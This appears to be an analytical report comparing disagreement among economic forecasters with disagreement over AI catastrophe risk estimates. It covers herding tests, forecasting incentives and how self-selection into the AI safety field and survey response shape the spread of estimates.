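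In early 2008, as the financial crisis developed, 50 forecasters gave an average 47% chance that output would fall in the current quarter and 43% in the next (The Bond Buyer, *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*, 2008). That summer, they gave a 46.6% chance of a fall in the last quarter of the year, up from 29.9% three months earlier (The Bond Buyer, *Professional Forecasters See Slower GDP Growth*, 2008). Output then fell at an annual rate of about 6%. By February 2009, 29 of 41 forecasters were more than 90% sure that output was falling, but they were much less sure when it would recover. Their median chance of a fall in the third quarter of 2009 was 45%, and their answers ran from under 20% to over 90%.

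The widest disagreement came in the pandemic. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), 42 forecasters expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 32.2% in the current quarter, and nearly everyone who gave a probability was sure that it would fall. Thirty-five also gave a probability that output would fall in the next quarter, and their answers were spread across all ten bands, from 10% or less to over 90%. The quartiles were at least as far apart in log-odds as the Summit's. The standard deviation was larger than the Summit's and slightly above 25 points, which is the most that differences in knowledge alone can produce on average among people who share a prior, whatever that prior is.

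US output has fallen in roughly one quarter in seven since the Second World War, which gave these economists a base rate for falling output, but not for an economy that governments had deliberately shut down and were about to reopen. When they forecast four quarters ahead, most expected roughly normal conditions, and the standard deviation dropped to 13 points. People who estimate AI risk have no normal conditions to base their estimates on. If they reason independently, their estimates should be at least as far apart as the economists' were in May 2020, unless they start from similar priors. However, this comparison uses one unusual quarter, and the economists may not have reasoned independently either.

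New data soon settled the economists' disagreement. By August 2020, the average chance they gave that output would fall in the third quarter had dropped from 44% to 12%, and output did rise. The average can shift in calmer times too. Between May and August 2026, it went from 25.1% to 13.3% for that year's third quarter, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, 2026) finds that news about the unemployment rate is particularly important when forecasters revise their views on growth. The US government normally publishes that rate every month, but nobody publishes a monthly number that bears as directly on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

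### When does disagreement track uncertainty?

Zarnowitz and Lambros used an earlier period of the same survey when they found that economists' best guesses were closer together than their own uncertainty warranted. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010) why the size of this gap varies. They divided each forecaster's error into a part that only that forecaster makes and a part caused by shocks that hit everyone, such as an unexpected war. This leads to

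uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of shared shocks

Suppose the forecasts of next year's growth have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and shared shocks typically move growth by 1 point. The total variance is 0.25 + 1, or 1.25, so disagreement makes up a fifth of it. If the typical shock doubles to 2 points and the forecasts stay the same, the total variance rises to 4.25. Uncertainty has more than tripled, but an observer who tracks only disagreement would miss the increase.

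Disagreement is therefore a good guide to changes in uncertainty only if shared shocks stay about the same size. It is also a better guide at short horizons, because fewer shocks can arrive before the outcome. Lahiri and Sheng found support for both points in data from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. Forecasters also tend to miss the same shocks in the same direction. FXStreet's *The sobering record of real GDP forecasts during recessions* (2022) describes an analysis of the survey since 1968, which found that errors are much larger in recessions and that the forecasts are mostly too optimistic.

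A probability already includes the forecaster's allowance for shocks, so we can apply the formula for yes-or-no events from the first section. In May 2026, disagreement made up about 6% of the uncertainty in the economists' average for four quarters ahead. In May 2020, it made up 31% for the next quarter, compared with 26% at the Summit. In ordinary times, then, economists broadly agree on how unsure to be. AI safety leaders disagree more about this, as economists did in May 2020.

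### Why do economists disagree about the distant future?

If economists differed only in what they knew, they should agree more about the distant future than about the near future. Early data on car sales may help an analyst forecast growth this quarter, but it is almost no help in forecasting growth two years from now. If economists agreed on the normal growth rate, their long-range forecasts would all be close to it.

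In *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010), Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann studied monthly forecasts of US growth and inflation for a given year, made as early as two years before that year ended. Disagreement was greatest at the longest horizons and shrank as the end of the year approached. Forecasters who were more optimistic than their colleagues also tended to stay that way. Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information can't explain this, and that the forecasters must have different priors or models. Disagreement also grew in recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on their priors.

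In all three Philadelphia Fed surveys in the table, the standard deviation of the probabilities is smaller for four quarters ahead than for the next quarter. This can be consistent with Patton and Timmermann's finding, because they measured disagreement about growth itself, and a gap in expected growth has less effect on the probability of a fall in GDP when forecasters are less certain. Suppose two economists expect annualised growth of 0.5% and 1% next quarter, with a typical error of 1 point. If errors follow a bell curve, they put the chance of a fall at 31% and 16%. For a year ahead, they expect growth of 1.5% and 2.5%, with a typical error of 2.5 points, so their probabilities are 27% and 16%. They disagree twice as much about growth a year ahead as about growth next quarter, but less about the probability of a fall.

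Most catastrophe estimates are for dates decades away, and even those for 2030 concern an event nobody has observed. Private information should help little with such estimates, much as early car sales figures help little in forecasting economic growth two years ahead. So if AI researchers resemble economists, differing priors and models probably cause most of their disagreement. That disagreement would also last longer than the economists', which shrinks as each year's data comes in.

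### A test for herding

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a way to tell copying from shared evidence in *Who Herds?* (2006), a study of financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Their test depends on which side of the outcome a forecast falls, and it doesn't matter how close the forecasts are to each other. It works as follows:

1. Record the consensus, the average of the forecasts already public when an analyst publishes a new one.
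2. Note whether the new forecast is above or below the consensus.
3. When the outcome is known, check whether the forecast fell on the consensus side of it. For a forecast above the consensus, this means that the outcome was higher still. For a forecast below the consensus, it means that the outcome was lower still.
4. Work out how often this happened, separately for forecasts above and below the consensus, and average the two shares.

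Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2%. After considering all the evidence, including the consensus, an economist expects 3%, with a typical error of 1 point. If she publishes 3%, growth will exceed her forecast half the time. If she herds toward the consensus and publishes 2.5%, growth will exceed her forecast 69% of the time. If she exaggerates her difference from the consensus and publishes 3.5%, growth will exceed it 31% of the time. An average share above 50% therefore points to herding, and one below 50% points to exaggeration.

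Averaging the two shares in the last step keeps a surprise that affects all forecasters from looking like herding. If the economy does unexpectedly well, forecasts above the consensus might fall on the consensus side of the outcome 70% of the time and forecasts below it only about 30% of the time, but the average would still be 50%. Shared information doesn't distort the result either, because it brings honest forecasts closer together without putting them on one side of the outcome.

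Bernhardt and his colleagues found that the analysts tended to publish forecasts further from the consensus than their information justified, which is the opposite of herding. In *Do Macroforecasters Herd?* (2018), Michael Clements tested the US survey's forecasts of inflation and growth for herding, and his results didn't support it either.

Noise can also push the average below 50%, so an average that low doesn't prove that anyone exaggerates on purpose. If the economist's extra point of growth comes from a spreadsheet error, and the consensus of 2% is right on average, the outcome will exceed her 3% only 16% of the time.

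Independent reasoning can have this effect too. Suppose two equally good economists have separate evidence and no strong prior. One says 3% and the other 2%, so the best estimate from all their evidence is 2.5%. If the first economist sticks to 3%, she will overshoot more often than not, even though she reported what she thinks. The test's benchmark of 50% for honest forecasts is based on the assumption that forecasters learn from the consensus. Someone who ignores the consensus, as independent reasoning requires, will usually score below 50%. The finding that analysts overshoot is therefore good evidence against widespread herding, but much weaker evidence that they are showing off.

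### Why forecasters might herd or exaggerate

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen describe two kinds of incentive in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In the first, forecasters want to seem well informed to clients, who compare their forecasts with outcomes. An unusual forecast is more likely to be badly wrong, so if clients take forecasts at face value, a forecaster can look better informed by moving their forecast towards what everyone initially expected. If clients understand this and correct for it, the model predicts that forecasts will be vaguer instead of shifted towards that initial expectation.

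The second incentive comes from contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. A forecaster who says 2% when fifty others also say 2% will rarely win, even if 2% is the best estimate. One who says 4% is less likely to be right, but would win alone if he were. Forecasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate how their views differ from everyone else's, so their forecasts are further apart than their real opinions.

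Both incentives seem to affect forecasts in practice. In a 2000 paper, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when their accuracy was the same, and that they stayed closer to the consensus. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, found the opposite tendency in twenty years of forecasts of US output. Many forecasters regularly departed from the consensus, even though it was more accurate than almost all of them. Differences between industries suggested that forecasters whose employers gained most from publicity departed furthest.

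Researchers who estimate AI risk may face similar pressures. A junior employee may not want to give a number that colleagues would find absurd, while a public commentator may get more attention for 99% than for 20%. The published spread is too narrow if the first pressure dominates and too wide if the second does. Without outcomes, nobody can use the herding test to find out which pressure is stronger.

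### Can short-term AI forecasts replace the missing outcomes?

The XPT's participants also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. Many of them made a first forecast alone before discussing the questions with a team, so their answers can be used to test for herding. If people herd on AI questions in general, it might show in these answers.

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-term forecasts with outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI. Three of these were about the best scores by mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

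| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect rapid progress in the same few AI models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the real factor may not be much above three. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The study also found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't show whose catastrophe estimates to trust.

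The same surprise would defeat the herding test. Suppose the consensus forecast for a test score is 70, every forecast is below 90, and the outcome is 90. Every forecast above 70 then errs toward the consensus, and every forecast below 70 errs away from it. The shares erring toward the consensus are 100% and 0%, which average 50% whether everyone copied or nobody did. Telling a true share of 60% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take about a hundred unrelated outcomes, and the XPT provides far fewer for AI.

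Yes-or-no questions also need a different version of the test, because the outcome is always 0% or 100%, which is more extreme than any forecast in between. The analyst can collect many cases in which people gave a higher probability than the consensus and count how often the event happened. If it happened 40% of the time when people said 30% and the consensus was 20%, those people had probably moved too far towards the consensus. The Philadelphia Fed has decades of quarterly answers that would suit this version. A regular survey on AI could eventually collect enough answers if it asked about many different developments.

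Even then, people might behave differently when they estimate the risk of extinction. A forecaster who copies others' predictions of a test score can lose accuracy, and this shows when the score comes out. Copying a catastrophe estimate carries no such penalty, and an audience can judge the estimate only by whether it sounds reasonable or interesting. A more direct check, which wouldn't require waiting for an outcome, would be to randomly assign researchers to give their estimates either anonymously or for publication under their names. If the named estimates were closer together, concern for reputation would be the likely reason.

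## How does self-selection into the field change the spread we see?

Someone's catastrophe estimate appears in a survey of AI safety researchers only if they find the arguments worth studying, join the field, stay in it, are invited to take the survey, respond and agree to give a number. People can drop out at each stage for reasons related to their estimate. If many do, the remaining answers may differ greatly from those the whole original group would have given, even if nobody copied anyone else.

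### Six chances to drop out

Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone and finds the idea silly will probably not read further. The available writing is also lopsided, because people who believe in a danger have a reason to write about it, while people who don't believe in it rarely write rebuttals. A smaller effect in the other direction is that some people keep quiet about arguments for a high risk because the details could help someone build a dangerous system.

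AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so the field's experts probably underestimate the time until human-level AI, perhaps by decades. Beliefs about danger could also influence what people work on, since expecting AI to go well is a reason to build it and expecting a disaster is a reason to work on safety.

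A safety researcher who comes to think the risk is 0.1% may move on to another problem. One who comes to think disaster is certain may leave too, because the work now seems pointless. Losing these pessimists would make the field look more moderate than the full group of people who have worked in it. Pessimists are probably less likely to leave than optimists, since MIRI's staff kept working on the problem even though their median estimate was 70% in 2021. But some of the most pessimistic people may give up research to campaign for a halt to AI development, and a survey of researchers would miss them.

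Organisers then decide whom to invite, and the people they invite decide whether to answer. Even those willing to answer may not have a number to give. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes this difficulty. Its author had joined a local effective altruism group in Finland, read material online and taken part in a course on AI safety.

People with striking estimates are also more likely to volunteer them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical people who each write a book about 2050 and expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books finds only the early ones. Likewise, an author who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 has little reason to bring it up. Concern for reputation may have the opposite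 effect. In the discussion of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, one suggested reason for the survey's high answers is that estimates published under people's names tend to be lower.

Several weak filters in a row have a strong combined effect. If 20% of a population is worried about AI, and worried people are 1.5 times as likely as others to pass each of the six stages, they are 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as likely to reach the final sample. They then make up 74% of it.

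### Trammell's argument

The economist Philip Trammell described how the first of these filters can mislead the people who pass it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of his essay. When people meet an unusual claim, they hear a first round of arguments for it, and each person judges the strength of those arguments with some random error. People who aren't convinced enough leave, while the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of those who have studied the claim in depth believe it. This would happen even if most people would reject the claim after being made to hear every argument.

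For example, suppose a claim depends on five steps, and 80% of people accept each step, regardless of what they think of the others. If people leave when they reject a step, then of 1,000 who hear the first, 800 hear the second, 640 the third, 512 the fourth and 410 the fifth, and 328 end up believing the claim. A believer can truthfully say that 80% of the people who heard the whole case were convinced. If all 1,000 had heard all of it, only 33% would have accepted every step.

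Believers also have an answer for each sceptic. The 672 people who left rejected different steps, and 80% of people would accept the step that any given sceptic rejected. Each sceptic will therefore seem to believers to have made an elementary mistake. Trammell points out that believers end up feeling very secure, whether or not the claim is true.

Noosphere89 adds that the problem is worse if a few people are far more able than everyone else. A small group might then hold an extreme view either because its members understand something others can't follow or because filtering has fooled them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. 1a3orn observes that a movement with a weak early argument should face fewer objections to its later ones, because the people who would have objected have already left. He compares this to an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible story saves the scammer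 time by driving away everyone except the most trusting.

Readers of the post raised two objections. Charlie Steiner doubted that people hear arguments in sequence and leave at a particular one. But he thought it would make little difference if they instead sampled all the arguments and lost patience with the whole subject. Raemon objected that the quality of the critics' replies is evidence too. He had distrusted the complicated case for AI risk but became more convinced over four years, partly because prominent critics didn't seem to understand or address its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies count in favour of a claim, but thought that filtering still limits how much anyone can learn from them. Raemon's experience also fits Trammell's description, since someone who keeps reading for four years must have found the first arguments fairly compelling.

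Trammell's argument explains why believers may be too confident, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. We would see the same 328 believers if the other 672 people had each made a mistake.

### What a cutoff does to a bell curve

The effect on the spread is easiest to calculate for truncation, where everyone below some cutoff disappears. Assume that people's estimates, in log-odds, follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and that only those above a cutoff c remain. Let

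α = (c − m)/s and λ = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

Here α is the distance from the mean to the cutoff in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. The people who remain have

mean = m + sλ

variance = s²(1 + αλ − λ²)

The average rises by λ standard deviations. The variance always falls, because λ is greater than both α and zero. For instance, if the cutoff is at the mean, α is 0 and λ is 0.80, so the variance falls to 36% of the original and the standard deviation falls by 40%.

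These formulas describe the spread in log-odds. There is no equally simple formula for percentage points, so the percentage results below come from numerical integration.

### A worked example

The following calculation is this report's own, not a published estimate. It assumes a population whose risk estimates are centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in log-odds, so the middle half of the estimates fall between 0.6% and 14%. Everyone whose estimate is below 8% then drops out.

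In log-odds, m is −3.48 and c is −2.44, so α is 0.41 and λ is 1.08. The mean rises to −3.48 + 2.5 × 1.08 = −0.78. The variance falls from 6.25 to 6.25 × 0.283 = 1.77. About 34% of the population remains.

| | Median | Mean | Middle half | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole population | 3% | 12.8% | 0.6–14% | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| after removing everyone below 8% | 25% | 34.0% | 14–49% | 24.6 | 1.3 |
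| Summit on Existential Security | 25% | 34.1% | 14–50% | 24.2 | about 1.3 |

The people who remain look almost exactly like the Summit attendees, although they come from a population whose typical member puts the risk at 3%.

The standard deviation fell by almost half in log-odds but rose slightly in percentage points. The two thirds of the population who dropped out all had estimates between 0% and 8%, which were close together in percentage points but very far apart in log-odds. Removing them took away most of the disagreement about how small the risk might be and left the disagreement between people at 10% and people at 70%. A wide spread in percentage points is therefore poor evidence that a field welcomes all opinions.

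The close match is weak evidence, because the standard deviation of 2.5 and the cutoff of 8% were chosen to produce it. The 3% is the median answer of the XPT's AI experts to a different question, asked in 2022, about extinction from AI alone. Other starting points match nearly as well. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median was 10% and 26% of answers were at least 25%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 in log-odds. Removing everyone below 8% from that population gives a median of 23% and a middle half of 14% to 41%. We therefore can't infer what the wider population believes from the Summit's answers.

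The Summit's answers show a faint sign of a missing lower end. On a full bell curve, both quartiles are equally far from the median. In log-odds, the Summit's lower quartile was 0.7 below the median and its upper quartile 1.1 above it, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 in the example. But with only 59 people, many of whom gave round numbers, this asymmetry could be due to chance.

The Summit's answers show no similar sign that people with very high estimates are filtered out. If the example also excluded people above 80%, its median would fall to 23% and its upper quartile to 42%, below the Summit's upper quartile of 50%. Nine of the 59 attendees (15%) said 70% or more, slightly above the 12% in the example when people above 80% are included.

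### A gradual cutoff

The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, so there can't have been a sharp cutoff at 8%. People also join or leave a field for many reasons besides their estimate, such as a job offer or a friend's encouragement.

To allow for this, add to each person's log-odds a random personal influence with a standard deviation of τ, and keep those whose total is above the cutoff. Let ρ² = s²/(s² + τ²), and measure α with the combined standard deviation, so that α = (c − m)/√(s² + τ²). With λ defined as before, the formulas become

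mean = m + ρsλ

variance = s²(1 + ρ²(αλ − λ²))

If τ is zero, these are the formulas for a sharp cutoff. If τ is very large, ρ approaches zero and the filter has almost no effect on estimates, because people enter and leave the field for reasons unrelated to their estimates.

With a τ of 0.5, the filter keeps 2% of the people who put the risk at 3%, 16% of those at 5%, half of those at 8% and nearly everyone at 25%. With a τ of 1, the filter is softer and keeps 15% of those at 3% and 31% of those at 5%.

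| Cutoff at 8% | Median | Mean | Middle half | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, log-odds | Share below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 25% | 34% | 14–49% | 24.6 | 1.3 | none |
| τ = 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 13–49% | 25.0 | 1.4 | 2% |
| τ = 1 | 23% | 32% | 11–48% | 25.8 | 1.6 | 9% |

The main result survives, since every version narrows the spread in log-odds and widens it in points. But the filter can't be very soft if the rest of the example is right. With a τ of 0.5, a group of 59 people has about a one-in-three chance of containing nobody below 5%. With a τ of 1, that chance is less than 1%. (Rounding weakens this test a little, because someone who thinks the risk is 4% may answer 5%.)

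### Did they arrive worried or become worried?

Safety researchers say instead that their estimates are high because studying the problem made them more concerned. If they are right, their estimates reflect knowledge that outsiders lack, and the absence of low estimates is no more suspicious than the absence of doctors who think smoking is harmless.

To separate the two accounts, we would need data on what people believed before they entered the field, which seem to be scarce. Several less direct findings help a little. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers how much they have thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. In the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts, those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave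 similar or somewhat higher answers. Among ordinary AI researchers, thinking about the subject seems neither to cause much concern nor to attract mainly people who are already worried. However, "a lot" of thought in this survey meant enough to have one's own views, which is far less than a career spent on the subject.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project hardly changed their minds, which counts against the idea that studying AI risk is enough to make people worried. But people who had never formed a view might respond differently.

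If studying the subject raised everyone's estimated odds by the same factor, the spread in log-odds would stay the same. If the median of the population in the example rose from 3% to 25% in this way, the middle half of answers would run from 6% to 64%, much wider than the Summit's 14% to 50%. To produce the Summit's answers, study would have to bring people closer together as well as make them more worried. This could happen, because people in the field read the same arguments.

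Nuclear experts also study a potential catastrophe for a living, yet a quarter of those in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less. Governments and universities employ people to work on nuclear weapons whether or not they expect a war, but someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe has fewer reasons to become an AI safety researcher. The comparison suggests that self-selection explains the lack of low answers in the AI survey, though the two surveys asked about different events, and the evidence about AI might be more worrying.

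Some critics suggest that incentives are a further cause, since safety researchers gain money and status if people think the risk is high. But AI companies gain if people think it is low, and most safety researchers could find well-paid work elsewhere. Without evidence about how strong these incentives are, people can use them to dismiss either side.

A better study would ask everyone starting an introductory course on AI safety to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe before the first session, then ask them again a few years later, including those who dropped out. If selection explains the gap, those who stayed will have started with higher estimates than those who left. If studying the subject explains it, both groups will have started with similar estimates, and the estimates of those who stayed will have risen.

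### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys?

Surveys of AI researchers in general avoid the effect of selection into the safety field, but researchers still choose whether to reply. AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 15% took part. At that response rate, if 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all those contacted who would do so could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, unless we make assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

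Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to be written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't reply because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers, and guessed that the survey reached more junior people and people keen to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. Dietterich's reason would remove sceptics in particular. Mitchell's would bias the results only if people who ignore such requests hold different views from those who reply.

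In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic argued that the low response rate made the results nearly useless as evidence of what AI researchers think. Some medical journals expect surveys to have response rates above 60%. The critic had also spoken to a computer scientist, sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, whose colleagues seemed much less worried than the survey suggested. The critic proposed inviting only 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

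Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion with an estimate of how large the bias could plausibly be. Of the respondents, 40% put the risk at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 20%. He found a factor of three implausible, because the invitation only mentioned progress in AI, and response rates differed between groups, such as academia and industry, by a factor of at most about 1.5. A factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share at about 30% or 50%.

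His figures come from dividing the odds of being worried in the sample by the ratio of response rates, worried to unworried. This gives the odds in the population. A 40% share in the sample is odds of 0.67. If worried experts are 3 times as likely to respond, the population odds are 0.22, or a share of 18%. If they are 1.5 times as likely, the odds are 0.44, or 31%.

AI Impacts gives several further reasons to expect the bias to be small. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and human extinction first came up on the third page. Only 10% of respondents said the social effects of such machines particularly interested them, so safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at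 about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation lowers the survey's estimates.

A 15% response rate is also less unusual than it sounds. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a typical response rate doesn't make a sample representative. AI Impacts' best evidence that its sample is representative comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, yet they gave the same median as everyone else. This doesn't rule out that some people refused for reasons like Dietterich's. When AI Impacts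 asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research.

Even a strong bias of this kind would change the spread less than the cutoff in the worked example does. If sceptics are a third as likely to respond as others, the survey will get fewer low answers, but it will still get some. A survey of AI researchers can therefore show how far apart opinions are even if its median is wrong.

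### Who was invited to the Summit?

When the Summit's organisers published their results, they noted that attendees had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. They also acknowledged that including only the 59 who agreed to share their answers could add bias.

One critic thought the problem was worse than that. He wrote that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared the outlook of one cluster within the field, asked them to read memos by some of its most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The most popular memos argued that the field should pay more attention to people using AI to seize power, and attendees then ranked this among their top priorities.

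An organiser replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it, and acknowledged that some attendees had seen the memos before answering. But many probably answered before reading them. Attendees' votes, not the organisers, soon determined which memos were most prominent. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

The complaint about memos mainly concerns the questions on priorities, since reading that humans might misuse AI needn't change anyone's estimate of the total risk. The complaint about invitations matters more for the spread. Another commenter listed five groups that might be missing, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. Academics would probably have given low answers, and MIRI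 and the campaigners high ones. Leaving out both low and high answers narrows the spread on either scale but might hardly change the average.

### Sceptics and forecasters are selected too

Self-selection can affect superforecasters as well as safety researchers, so we can't assume that superforecasters are an unfiltered group. If forecasters who put the risk above some level leave to work on AI safety, the same sorting that gives safety researchers high estimates will leave the remaining forecasters with low ones.

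In the worked example, the people below 8% were simply removed. If they instead become the forecasters, one population splits into two groups:

| Group | Median | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| forecasters, below 8% | 1.0% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| safety researchers, above 8% | 25% | 24.6 | 1.3 |

The forecasters' estimates are closer together in percentage points and further apart in log-odds. The same is true of the XPT's superforecasters when compared with the Summit attendees. Sorting alone can therefore produce both the gap between the groups and the contrast in their spreads, even if everyone reasons independently and nobody changes their mind. But sorting can't be the whole explanation, because few forecasters change careers over a single estimate, and the XPT's superforecasters had a lower median and much more extreme answers than the forecasters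 in this example. The superforecasters were also selected for short-term accuracy, which may have lowered their estimates.

Audiences also choose whom to listen to. One participant in an online discussion said they only paid attention to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and knew of almost nobody who passed this test and put the risk below 10%. Another pointed out that someone who thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to demonstrate this ability, just as someone who thinks tax policy is unimportant won't become known for careful reasoning about taxes. The test therefore excludes many people because of their conclusions, however well they reason.

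Researchers could avoid most of these filters only by choosing people before they had formed an opinion. They could pick people at random from, say, everyone who finished a doctorate in computer science in a given year, pay them enough that nearly all take part, and have them study the best arguments on both sides before giving an estimate. This is close to the case Trammell imagines, in which people chosen at random have to hear every argument. The spread of these estimates would be a much better baseline for independent reasoning than the spread among any group of volunteers.
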